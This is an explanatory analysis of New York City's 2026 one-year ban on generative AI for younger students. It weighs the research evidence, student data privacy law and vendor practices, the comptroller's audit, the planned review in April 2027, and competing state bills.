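New York City Public Schools' resources for families include one report about AI in education, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, published in January 2026 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. Brookings concluded that, for now, the risks of generative AI in children's education overshadow the benefits. It drew on interviews and consultations with hundreds of students, parents, teachers and technologists in 50 countries, and on a review of more than 400 studies.

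Brookings called its method a "premortem", which means imagining that a plan has failed and working out why before carrying it out. This is a sensible way to find risks, and Brookings asked a very wide range of people. The method gathers informed worries and existing research, but it can't measure whether a ten-year-old learns more or less with a particular AI tutor. The report's subtitle, "Prosper, Prepare, Protect", suggests both use and protection, which is closer to the city's plan for high schools than to its ban for younger children.

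The department doesn't present the report as the basis for the policy, and neither Mamdani nor Samuels named any study at the announcement.

### Whether the science changed between March and September

Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has worked on education technology at Harvard and MIT, argues that the science does not explain the change from the March guidance to the September ban. It says that no major new publications appeared in those six months and that the policy rests on "politics, not science".

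The first part is not quite right, because the Sierra Leone results came out in June and both Tennessee papers in August. Shortly before classes began, Chalkbeat suggested in a newsletter that city officials might want to take note of the Khanmigo findings. But these papers don't support the city's account, because none of them found that AI harmed middle school students' learning. They suggest that tutors that withhold answers have small or uncertain benefits and that students mostly ignore them. These findings don't obviously lead to a ban. An official who changed course because of them might instead have required strict design standards or stopped paying for chatbots that nobody used.

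Samuels's own explanation in May, that the department had misjudged how families felt, also supports Vital City on what caused the change.

The best reply is that a government needn't wait for proof of harm, as State Senator Jabari Brisport argued at the announcement. He said lawmakers had more than a decade of evidence about smartphones and social media before the state restricted phones in schools, and he was glad the city wasn't waiting that long with AI. On this view, the burden of proof has changed since March, when teachers could try AI unless someone showed it was harmful. Companies must now show that it helps. Either approach to risk is reasonable when the evidence is this thin.

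The ban is easiest to defend for the youngest children, because there is almost no evidence that AI helps them learn and they have plenty to learn without it. Vital City largely agrees, and mainly objects to the limits on high school students. The ban is harder to defend for seventh- and eighth-graders, because the research on that age group is more developed and slightly favourable to AI.

### What students lose

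In a statement published by Chalkbeat, Richard Buery of the Robin Hood Foundation called the ban "not the right call", partly because schools already use AI tools to give students faster feedback. A 2026 trial with 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 provides some evidence for his example. GPT-4's comments on essay drafts led to revisions about as good as those that followed teachers' comments. The students were older than those covered by the ban, but if the result holds for seventh-graders, a teacher with 120 essays could give every student useful comments the same day instead of two weeks later.

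How much students lose depends on how much they were using the tools. A student who spends two to five minutes a week with an AI tutor loses very little without it. Schools can also keep Khan Academy's exercises, the part that seems to have worked in Tennessee. The exercises work without Khanmigo, and half an hour of practice a week fits easily within the recommended limits for grades 3 to 8.

A good feedback tool that students use every week would be a bigger loss, and Coursemojo may be one. The city hasn't published any assessment of how the programs it restricted affected students, so neither Buery nor officials can show how large the loss is.

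### Whether poorer children lose most

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise told Klein that the policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects that only richer children will learn to use AI at home.

A trial with 179 American undergraduates, most of them engineering students, gives him some support. Those who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it. If the same is true of younger students, a child who practises at home could arrive in ninth grade with an advantage.

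But putting AI in classrooms wouldn't necessarily close the gap. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at math gained the most. If the trend in that trial is roughly a straight line, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google's researchers write that new classroom technology often widens gaps in this way. The Tennessee students who rarely asked Khanmigo for help were the ones who had fallen behind, and a chatbot that helps only when asked suits confident students better. Walker and colleagues conclude that there is still very little evidence on whether AI makes education more or less equal.

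Brizard is more convincing about familiarity with AI than about learning math or reading. The moratorium allows the city to teach younger students about AI without letting them use it, which could address part of his concern.

Human tutoring helps children who are behind far more than any AI tutor in the Tennessee trials did, and richer families can afford it. If poorer children need teachers more than they need chatbots, as officials argue, the fairest policy to pair with the ban would be to provide more tutors, but officials promised none in the guidance or the announcement.

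## The officials' argument about student data and company profit

Officials also objected to the companies that sell classroom AI. Samuels said he didn't want technology in classrooms if parents and teachers didn't understand it or know what information it collected. Mamdani promised families that "big tech" would not mine their children's data. He said AI companies exist to make a profit, whether they build "sports betting models or an education tool", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript.

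The complaints about student data and company profit overlap. In the AIM Coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026), Shannon Ritchey, a parent, objected to paying AI companies for products that use students' data "to enhance their own bottom line". On this view, the companies profit from both the contract and the students' data.

### What state law requires of vendors

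New York already has a fairly strict law on this, Education Law 2-d. It covers information from school records that could identify a student, and it binds any company that receives such information under a written agreement with a school system. According to the New York State Senate's *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information* (2024), the company must:

- use the records only for the purposes named in its contract
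- get a parent's written consent before giving them to anyone not working on the contract, unless a law or court order requires it
- encrypt the data and train the staff who handle it
- report any breach to the school system without unreasonable delay

The school system has to publish some details of each contract, including what the data is for, where the company stores it and what happens to it when the contract ends.

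A company that fails to report a breach can be fined $5,000 or up to $10 per affected person, whichever is greater, subject to a cap. For a breach involving 3,000 students, the fine is at most $30,000, which is very little for a national vendor. If a company releases data unlawfully, the state can also bar it from a school system's records for up to five years. Losing access to New York City's records for that long would cost a vendor much more than the fine.

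The strictest rule concerns commercial use. The law forbids selling student data or using it for marketing, and the New York State Education Department (2019) defined commercial use to include using the data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". *Commercial and Marketing* (DeCandia, 2023), a memo from the state's chief privacy officer, told school leaders that their contracts must prohibit such use. Read literally, the rule bars a vendor from using a child's mistakes to improve the program the child is using. Student Privacy Compass, a website about student privacy rules, warned that the definition could be unworkable for companies. The problem is greater with AI, because companies often improve a model by training it on what users do.

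The protection is weakest for software used without a contract review. At an earlier hearing, the New York City Council noted that programs chosen by individual schools, including free ones, did not always get the checks that citywide contracts get.

### Amira's recordings of children's voices

Amira, the reading tutor the city has barred, can only work by listening to a child read. According to Amira Learning's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers schools across the United States, the company records the child's voice and notes which stories she reads and where she taps. It also holds her name, school email address, class and grade, and sometimes a parent's email address. By default, the company keeps the recordings for as long as the child uses the program under the school's license. If the school leaves, the company deletes the data or removes identifying details, usually within weeks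 or a few months.

The company also uses the recordings "to improve the AI models supporting our Services", which seems to conflict with New York's definition of commercial use. Amira Learning says it complies with 2-d. That could be true if its contract with New York forbids what the national policy allows, or if the recordings no longer count as identifiable.

The second defence is weaker than it looks. Amira Learning writes in *Amira's Privacy Commitment* that it stores audio under a numeric ID that is "almost impossible to match back" to a student. But it also offers to block teachers from listening to a student's audio if a district asks, so by default someone can evidently match a recording to a student. DeCandia lists a student number among the details that can identify a child indirectly.

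The rest of the company's answer is stronger. The company says it has never had a breach, doesn't sell student data and doesn't put any into public models such as ChatGPT. If a district asks, it will also delete test recordings by midnight the same day, never store audio from tutoring, or provide a paper test. These are good options, but neither the company nor the department appears to have said publicly whether New York asked for them.

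Whether a recording counts as biometric data is a separate dispute. The state education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools and left decisions about other "biometric identifying technology" to local officials, who must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and "parental input" (Rosa, 2023). WAMC's *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023) describes biometric technology as covering any measurable physical or behavioral characteristic, which is broad enough to include a voice. Haimson relied on the commissioner's guidance in her petition.

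Amira's best reply rests on the word "identifying." The program uses a child's voice to determine which word she has read. It doesn't need her voice to identify her because she has logged in. A voiceprint, a numerical profile that can recognize a speaker, could identify her, but the company says it doesn't make them. Read strictly, the order therefore probably doesn't apply to Amira, and even where it does apply, it requires considering parents' input, not getting their consent. The parents' worry is still reasonable, because someone could later make a voiceprint from a stored recording, and a child can't change her voice the way she can change a password.

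Parents in New Mexico have raised the same objection. Sally DeRadke, whose child attends school in Albuquerque, told Education Week (2026) that Amira had collected her child's data for a year without her knowledge or consent. nm.news reported that advocates there gave the school board nearly 800 signatures in August calling for a halt, and complained that the district's opt-out form didn't mention AI.

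The privacy objection doesn't depend on generative AI. Amira Learning tells families in *Amira and Your Child's Privacy* that a person has approved every response in advance. If so, the tutor composes nothing new for the child, but it still records her. Haimson wrote in a December 2025 letter published by NYC Public School Parents that another vendor, EPS, also processes students' voices. The objection supports a rule about recording children, which the city hasn't written.

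### The comptroller's audit

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's April 2026 audit is the best evidence for the data argument, though much of it counts against the department. The auditors concluded that the department "does not have a clear understanding" of the data it collects, as Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) reported. They counted 141 security incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, some at vendors and some in the department's own systems. The audit covered March 2020 to September 2025, according to Tully Legal's *Are You at Risk?*, so the failures it found predate Samuels.

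| What the auditors found | What the department answered |
|---|---|
| It reported nearly half of the incidents to the state after the 10-day limit, and told families after the 60-day limit in about 11% of cases | Outside companies' investigations took time, but it would try to be faster |
| Nearly 43,000 employees, about a quarter, had not completed annual privacy training | It would look for ways to raise the number, but tracking only the staff who handle sensitive data would be complex |
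| It had no central record of which programs each school used | It would create a way to track them, but it already vetted vendors centrally |

The late notices were one to 460 days overdue, GovTech reported. The department accepted most of the recommendations and pointed to improvements such as a new privacy page for families. The auditors found no direct violation of FERPA, the main federal law on student records.

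The auditors had the better argument on the last row of the table. Central vetting shows that a product is allowed, but not which schools use it. Hackers broke into PowerSchool, a student records program, in December 2024. The department didn't learn of the breach until January, and then had to ask schools one by one whether they used the program. It eventually found four affected schools, with more than 3,000 students. Class Size Matters (2025), the advocacy group that Haimson directs, says that officials first told reporters no city schools were affected, and that parents heard only in early April.

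The auditors also surveyed schools about record systems other than the department's two central ones. Of the 528 schools that replied, 218 together used at least 70 different applications. So Samuels is right that officials don't know enough about what companies collect, but the department could have learned much of this by keeping a list of the applications schools use.

According to Class Size Matters, the department also revised its privacy regulation in May 2025 to let schools share more student details with vendors and other outsiders unless parents opted out.

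### The companies' part in the March guidance

Google and OpenAI sat on the council that advised on the March guidance. In NYC Public School Parents' *While we rally for a moratorium on AI* (2026), Haimson writes that former chancellor David Banks appointed the council shortly before he left, and that most of its members were department officials and vendors. She sat on a separate AI working group, and says the department promised it a chance to comment on the guidance before publication but never gave it one. BetaNYC reports that the department's Data Privacy Working Group was also excluded.

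If these accounts are right, companies with products to sell could advise on the rules before they were released, while the privacy advocates could not. That is a bad process even if the companies gave sensible advice. The 29 City Council members who asked for a pause in June also complained that the guidance did not sufficiently engage parents and teachers or address student privacy, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026).

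It is harder to show what the companies gained from their efforts. The guidance ruled out AI for grading and counselling, which vendors presumably wanted to sell, but it left students' use of AI largely to teachers, which suited the vendors. No public document appears to show who asked for what.

Haimson also describes closer ties to Google, writing that at least 18 senior department officials went to an education technology conference the company co-sponsored in San Diego in April. She writes that Google also subsidized the guidance itself. Going to a conference isn't improper, and officials who buy software need to see it somewhere. Her better example, though she heard it from a friend, is a teacher who asked fifth-graders to draw a picture about a poem and told them they could upload the poem to Gemini and let it make the picture.

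In March, Samuels gave the department's defence, saying AI could make educators' work more efficient and leave them more time for students, News 12 reported. That is a legitimate reason to want the products and to ask their makers what they can do, but it doesn't explain leaving the privacy group out.

It also doesn't explain the non-disclosure agreements that officials cited when they refused to name the AI products in schools, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026). Such agreements are a normal part of the city's compliance process for large software contracts, alongside checks on data protection and cloud security. They may well protect technical details that should stay private. But they can hardly cover a product's name, since Education Law 2-d requires the New York City Department of Education to publish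 information about each contract that involves student data, and the department has a public list of those vendors. That list wouldn't necessarily show which products contained AI. Officials struggled to tell the City Council which ones did in June, so perhaps they didn't know.

### How far these reasons support the rule

The moratorium would not have prevented the worst breach in the audit, in which hackers took the personal information of about 820,000 current and former students from Illuminate, an online grading platform. A ban on chatbots doesn't apply to grading software, and it wouldn't have affected PowerSchool's student records either.

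Privacy risks also continue after eighth grade. Many city high schools use Naviance, PowerSchool's program for college applications. NYC Public School Parents reported in April that PowerSchool and the Chicago schools had agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle a lawsuit over Naviance. The suit alleged that the program passed students' names, ID numbers and private messages with teachers to Google, Microsoft and another company through ad tracking, which is an older technology than generative AI.

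There is still a decent privacy argument for keeping chatbots away from young children. A child can type anything into a chatbot, including details about a parent's illness or where she lives, while a gradebook holds what the school enters. *Educational Agency Data Collection Transparency and Restrictions*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, also requires schools to minimize the student data they collect and pass on. Removing chatbots that classes don't need is an easy way to do that. But a fifteen-year-old has at least as much to confide as a nine-year-old, so this argument doesn't explain why the ban ends before ninth grade.

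The profit argument does even less to explain why the ban stops before high school. Publishers and laptop makers also seek profit, and the city still buys from them. A company's profit motive is a good reason to distrust its research and to keep it from drafting the rules, but it doesn't show that a product is bad for a twelve-year-old and acceptable for a high school student. Three of the five high school pilots, Edia, Brisk Teaching and Intel's, use commercial products.

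The city responds that it checked those products. Mamdani called the five pilots "rigorously vetted" and said that teachers had vouched for them. New York City Public Schools says all five passed the ERMA review, which it uses to check that vendors comply with 2-d. The weekly time limits should also reduce how much data each product collects.

But Mamdani also described the 38 flagged products as "previously allowed", so presumably most of them had passed the same review. If passing ERMA is a reason to allow Edia, it should have counted in Amira's favour too. The city could reply that the 38 failed because of their AI rather than their data handling, but then privacy didn't decide their cases. Critics don't accept the vetting either. Haimson (2026), in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*, objected to the AI pilots, among other products.

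The department would help parents most by giving them the terms it has agreed with each of the five vendors. Parents could then check whether Brisk may use a student's writing to improve its AI. The law already entitles families to know the purposes for which a vendor may use their child's data, but the department's page about the pilots doesn't list those purposes.

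## The one-year term and the review due in April 2027

The moratorium ends with the 2026-27 school year unless the city renews it. Mamdani called it "by design a finite one-year policy". A reporter asked why he had chosen one year when parents and advocates wanted two. He replied that the city needed "a time period to evaluate the results of this policy", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. He said he would extend or amend the moratorium depending on the results.

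That is a reason for a review, but not for the ban to expire when the review ends. The city could have announced a two-year ban and reviewed it after the first year. If officials do nothing, the one-year ban will lapse in the summer of 2027, whereas a two-year ban would continue. Chalkbeat fairly described the term as "at least" this school year, since Mamdani left open an extension. When asked whether the limits could loosen next year, he promised only "evidence-based decisions".

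BetaNYC hints at a political motive. In June, outside groups spent more than $21 million on a Manhattan congressional primary that became a fight over whether states may regulate AI, and BetaNYC thinks any administration watching that race had reason to give itself more time. This is speculation, and a two-year ban would have given the administration longer.

### The case for two years

The AIM Coalition had asked for two years. Haimson's petition called on the city to stop signing contracts for AI products and build a rigorous way to assess their risks before they entered classrooms. After the announcement, the campaigners said one year was too short for a thorough review and a long-term policy, K-12 Dive reported. They asked the city to extend the pause.

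Fairplay, a national nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, agreed. Its *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026) called the policy "too short-term", with "too many exceptions", and said it didn't address racial bias or environmental harm. Fairplay thinks two years would produce a more "democratic and durable" policy. Its national campaign asks for five years. According to Class Size Matters, more than 200 groups and experts had signed the campaign's letter by April.

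Fairplay's statement doesn't list the exceptions the group would remove. The city could drop the high school pilots at any time, but federal law requires it to keep the exemption for disability plans.

Haimson also compared AI to cellphones, which took more than ten years to get out of schools. "We can't afford that again," she told Fortune (2026). The comparison is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show how long a ban should last.

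The department's own admissions are a better argument for a two-year moratorium. Its privacy review still doesn't cover teaching quality or bias, and officials have only promised to add those checks. Hiring people, writing standards and testing dozens of products could easily take more than a year. If the moratorium ends first, AI products could return to classrooms under much the same checks as before.

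The best argument for a one-year term is that the evidence behind the ban is thin, especially for seventh- and eighth-graders. A government that restricts something on weak evidence should have to justify the restriction again soon. This argument holds only if the city learns something during the year.

### The Technology in Schools Coalition

The city has given the review to a new advisory group, the Technology in Schools Coalition, which is separate from the AIM Coalition. The city says the group will be made up of students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union partners and experts. It does not appear to have published the members' names, or said how many there will be or who chooses them.

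Two people identified themselves as members in the press release from the NYC Mayor's Office. Assembly Member Robert Carroll said he was proud to serve on the "advisory panel", and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC said the same of the "task force". They already hold different public positions. Carroll has written a state bill that is stricter than the city's ban, and Samuels wants high school students to have more access to AI. The balance among the other members could matter a great deal if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

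The press release says the group will "assess the impact" of the moratorium and the pilots and publish a report, while New York City Public Schools says the group will advise on the future of classroom technology and deliver "a report of policy recommendations in April 2027". The second task is much easier because a group can recommend a policy without measuring anything.

The coalition was slow to start. Chancellor Samuels had promised "real monitoring built in from day one", but in early October, about three weeks into the school year, the department still stated on its website that it "is forming" the coalition. No meeting appears to have been publicly reported since then. If the coalition first met in January, it would have about three months to gather evidence and write its report.

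The coalition can only advise. Neither the press release nor the guidance states who makes the final decision. It is presumably up to Mamdani and the chancellor, since Mamdani controls the school system and said "we will extend it". They have not promised to follow the recommendations or to explain why if they don't.

Mamdani said the city would consult teachers, parents and students "when the school year ends". That is late June, two months or more after the report is due. The two dates are compatible if the report is meant to start that discussion. An April report would also help principals, who choose software and set budgets before the summer. In 2026 they learned the rules eight days before classes began.

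### Measuring the effect of the ban

To measure the ban's effect on learning, the coalition would need to estimate how students would have done without it. The simplest way is to compare them with similar students not under the ban, but district schools have no such group because the rule took effect in all of them at once. Charter schools in the city may still allow AI, but they differ from district schools in other ways, and some may have their own bans.

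The coalition could compare this year's students with last year's, but much else changes from year to year, including teachers, curriculums and the tests themselves. The limits on tablets and laptops began the same day as the AI ban. If third-graders read better in 2027, nobody could tell which rule had helped, or whether either had.

A before-and-after comparison also requires data from before the ban, but the city has published no figures on how much students used AI in earlier years and has withheld its survey of schools.

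Students probably used AI so little before the ban that any effect of removing it would be hard to see in test scores. Suppose one student in ten had used an AI tutor that raised scores by 0.07 standard deviations a year, about the gain in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with its chatbot. Taking the tutor away would lower the citywide average by 0.007 standard deviations. If about half of students normally pass a test, the pass rate would fall by roughly 0.3 percentage points, far less than it often moves in an ordinary year. If AI had instead lowered scores by the same amount, the gain from removing it would be just as hard to detect.

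The city could still learn from the products it removed. Amira, the barred reading tutor, was in 222 schools, and researchers could check whether reading progress changed more there than in similar schools that never had it. The schools didn't get Amira by lottery, and the study would cover only one product, but the comparison would be far more informative than a citywide average. The company's records of how long each child used the tutor would also help.

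The coalition can also find out, without test scores, whether schools followed the rules, which students lost tools they needed and what teachers did with the time. Those answers would help the city write better rules, though they wouldn't show whether children learned more.

### Whether state test results could arrive in time

Spring 2027 state test results will almost certainly come out after the April deadline. New York usually gives its reading and math tests in April and May, and the city has usually published the results in August or later. On that schedule, many students will not have finished the tests when the coalition reports. Mamdani could wait for the scores before deciding, but schools would then again learn the rules just before September.

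The tests also start in third grade, so they provide no scores for the youngest children, who face the strictest limits. Students take other required reading and math assessments during the year, and the fall and winter scores should be available by April. Those scores are the best test data the coalition could realistically use, though there would still be no comparison group.

### What the pilots can add

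The department is developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the five high school pilots. It has not announced an evaluation plan for the moratorium, which affects about twelve times the maximum number of students the pilots could include.

High schools apply to join, so the participants are not a random sample. A school that applies to use Quill, the writing program, probably has English teachers who like trying new things, and its students might improve faster than others even without it. Students also spend little time on the program. At 15 minutes a week, a class that started in October would have used Quill for about six hours by the end of March. Even a clear result for tenth-graders wouldn't show how AI affects elementary school students.

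Vital City's essay criticizes the policy but praises the promise to treat the year as an experiment. It asked the city to publish, within weeks, the outcomes it would measure, the data it would collect and its research partners. The department does not appear to have done so. The essay suggests watching whether students think or just click, and comparing their test scores with those of similar classes. It also proposes that teachers who have set the same essay for years compare work from 2023 with work from 2027. That idea is attractive but risky, because a 2027 essay might contain text from a chatbot the student used at home.

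The city could easily get better evidence by using its limit of five classes per school. If eight classes at a school wanted to join, the school could choose five by lottery and compare them with the other three. One school's results would reveal little, but 50 schools doing this could produce a respectable trial. Erin Mote of InnovateEDU told K-12 Dive that she sees the pause as a chance to build evidence on future tools, and these lotteries would be an inexpensive way to start.

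### A staggered start

A staggered start would have told the city much more about the ban itself. For middle schools, it could have worked like this:

1. In September, the department records how much AI each school uses and tests students in reading and math.
2. It draws lots. Half the schools begin the ban at once, and the other half begin a year later.
3. Both halves follow the same screen limits, so that only the AI rule differs.
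4. In winter and spring, researchers compare the two halves.

With enough schools, a lottery makes the two halves similar on average, so a clear difference in scores would probably come from the ban. The first results would have been ready for an April report, and state test scores would have followed.

Many parents would have hated this. The AIM Coalition already calls students in the pilots "guinea pigs", and families in the second half would have asked why their children had to wait for protection. The city could have answered that those schools would carry on as they had since March. But a mayor who tells parents that AI interferes with learning can't easily leave it in half the middle schools.

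He could still run the same experiment in reverse. If the city decides to relax the ban for seventh and eighth grade, it could let a randomly chosen group of schools use one approved tool in September 2027 and keep the ban in the rest. A second year of the ban in every school would provide the missing test scores but no comparison group.

### The state bills

The state could make this decision instead of the city. In November 2025, ten months before the city's announcement, Carroll introduced a bill to keep most AI out of classrooms before ninth grade. The bill goes further than the city's policy, although he described it as "very similar" at the press conference. The New York State Assembly's *AN ACT to amend the education law* (2025), as the bill is titled, or A9190, defines AI to include any machine that reaches decisions with an algorithm or a model built from data. That definition would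 cover math software that only picks the next exercise, which the city allows, and arguably a spell checker.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes announced a broader bill, the FOCUS Act, in August. *Make classrooms analog again?* (Gould, 2026) reports that it would limit screens as well as AI. The text of New York State Senate bill S10685 matches that description.

| | City policy | A9190 (Carroll) | S10685 (Gounardes) |
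|---|---|---|---|
| AI it restricts | Generative AI | Almost any automated decision-making | Generative and conversational AI on school-issued devices |
| Grades under the AI rule | 2-K to 8, with limited use in high school | All before ninth grade | Pre-K to 12 |
| Individual devices | None through grade 2, recommended caps through grade 8 | No rule | None through grade 5, shared computers in grades 6 to 8, parental consent in high school |
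| Disability exception | Technology in a student's plan, and other necessary tools | Diagnosis and "explicit instruction interventions" | Devices in a student's plan, and assistive tools |
| English learners | Keep necessary tools | No exception | Exception for translation |

The disability exception in Carroll's bill is narrow. The bill appears to ban eye-tracking software that lets a child type, because the software provides neither a diagnosis nor instruction. Federal law would still protect a child who needed it.

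Gounardes's bill would address two problems that New York City has left open by requiring companies to tell the state attorney general about significant changes to their products and to attest that at least one independent study has shown better academic results. False statements could cost up to $15,000 per violation.

A9190 went to the Assembly's education committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50, and LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10133* lists an identical Senate bill from 30 April. Neither chamber appears to have voted on its bill. Bills lapse when the two-year session ends in December, so Carroll would have to reintroduce A9190 in January 2027.

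The Assembly held a hearing on AI in schools on 1 December. In *The future of AI in New York's schools*, News 12 expected the hearing to help shape the coming session and named the FOCUS Act among the bills up for debate. Melinda Person, president of the state teachers' union, told the channel that schools were in a "wild west" where companies sell whatever they can. Her union wants rules that vary by grade.

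State education officials told the hearing that districts were best placed to choose their own tools. Clark (2026) reported in *'Shame on you'* that Carroll asked whether the state should really have more than 730 separate AI policies. Michael Benedetto, who chairs the education committee, did not say which approach he preferred, but he recalled opposing the state's phone ban because he trusted districts to act. That is a bad sign for Carroll, whose bill went to Benedetto's committee. But the phone ban passed anyway, with Governor Hochul's support. She praised the city's moratorium in September but did not call for a statewide one.

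A9190 has no end date, so it could keep AI out of the younger grades long after the city's ban expires. It would take effect on the first 1 July after becoming law. If Hochul signed it in June 2027, it would start at about the time the city's ban ended. If she signed it that December, it would not start until July 2028, and the city would have to set its own policy for the 2027–28 school year.
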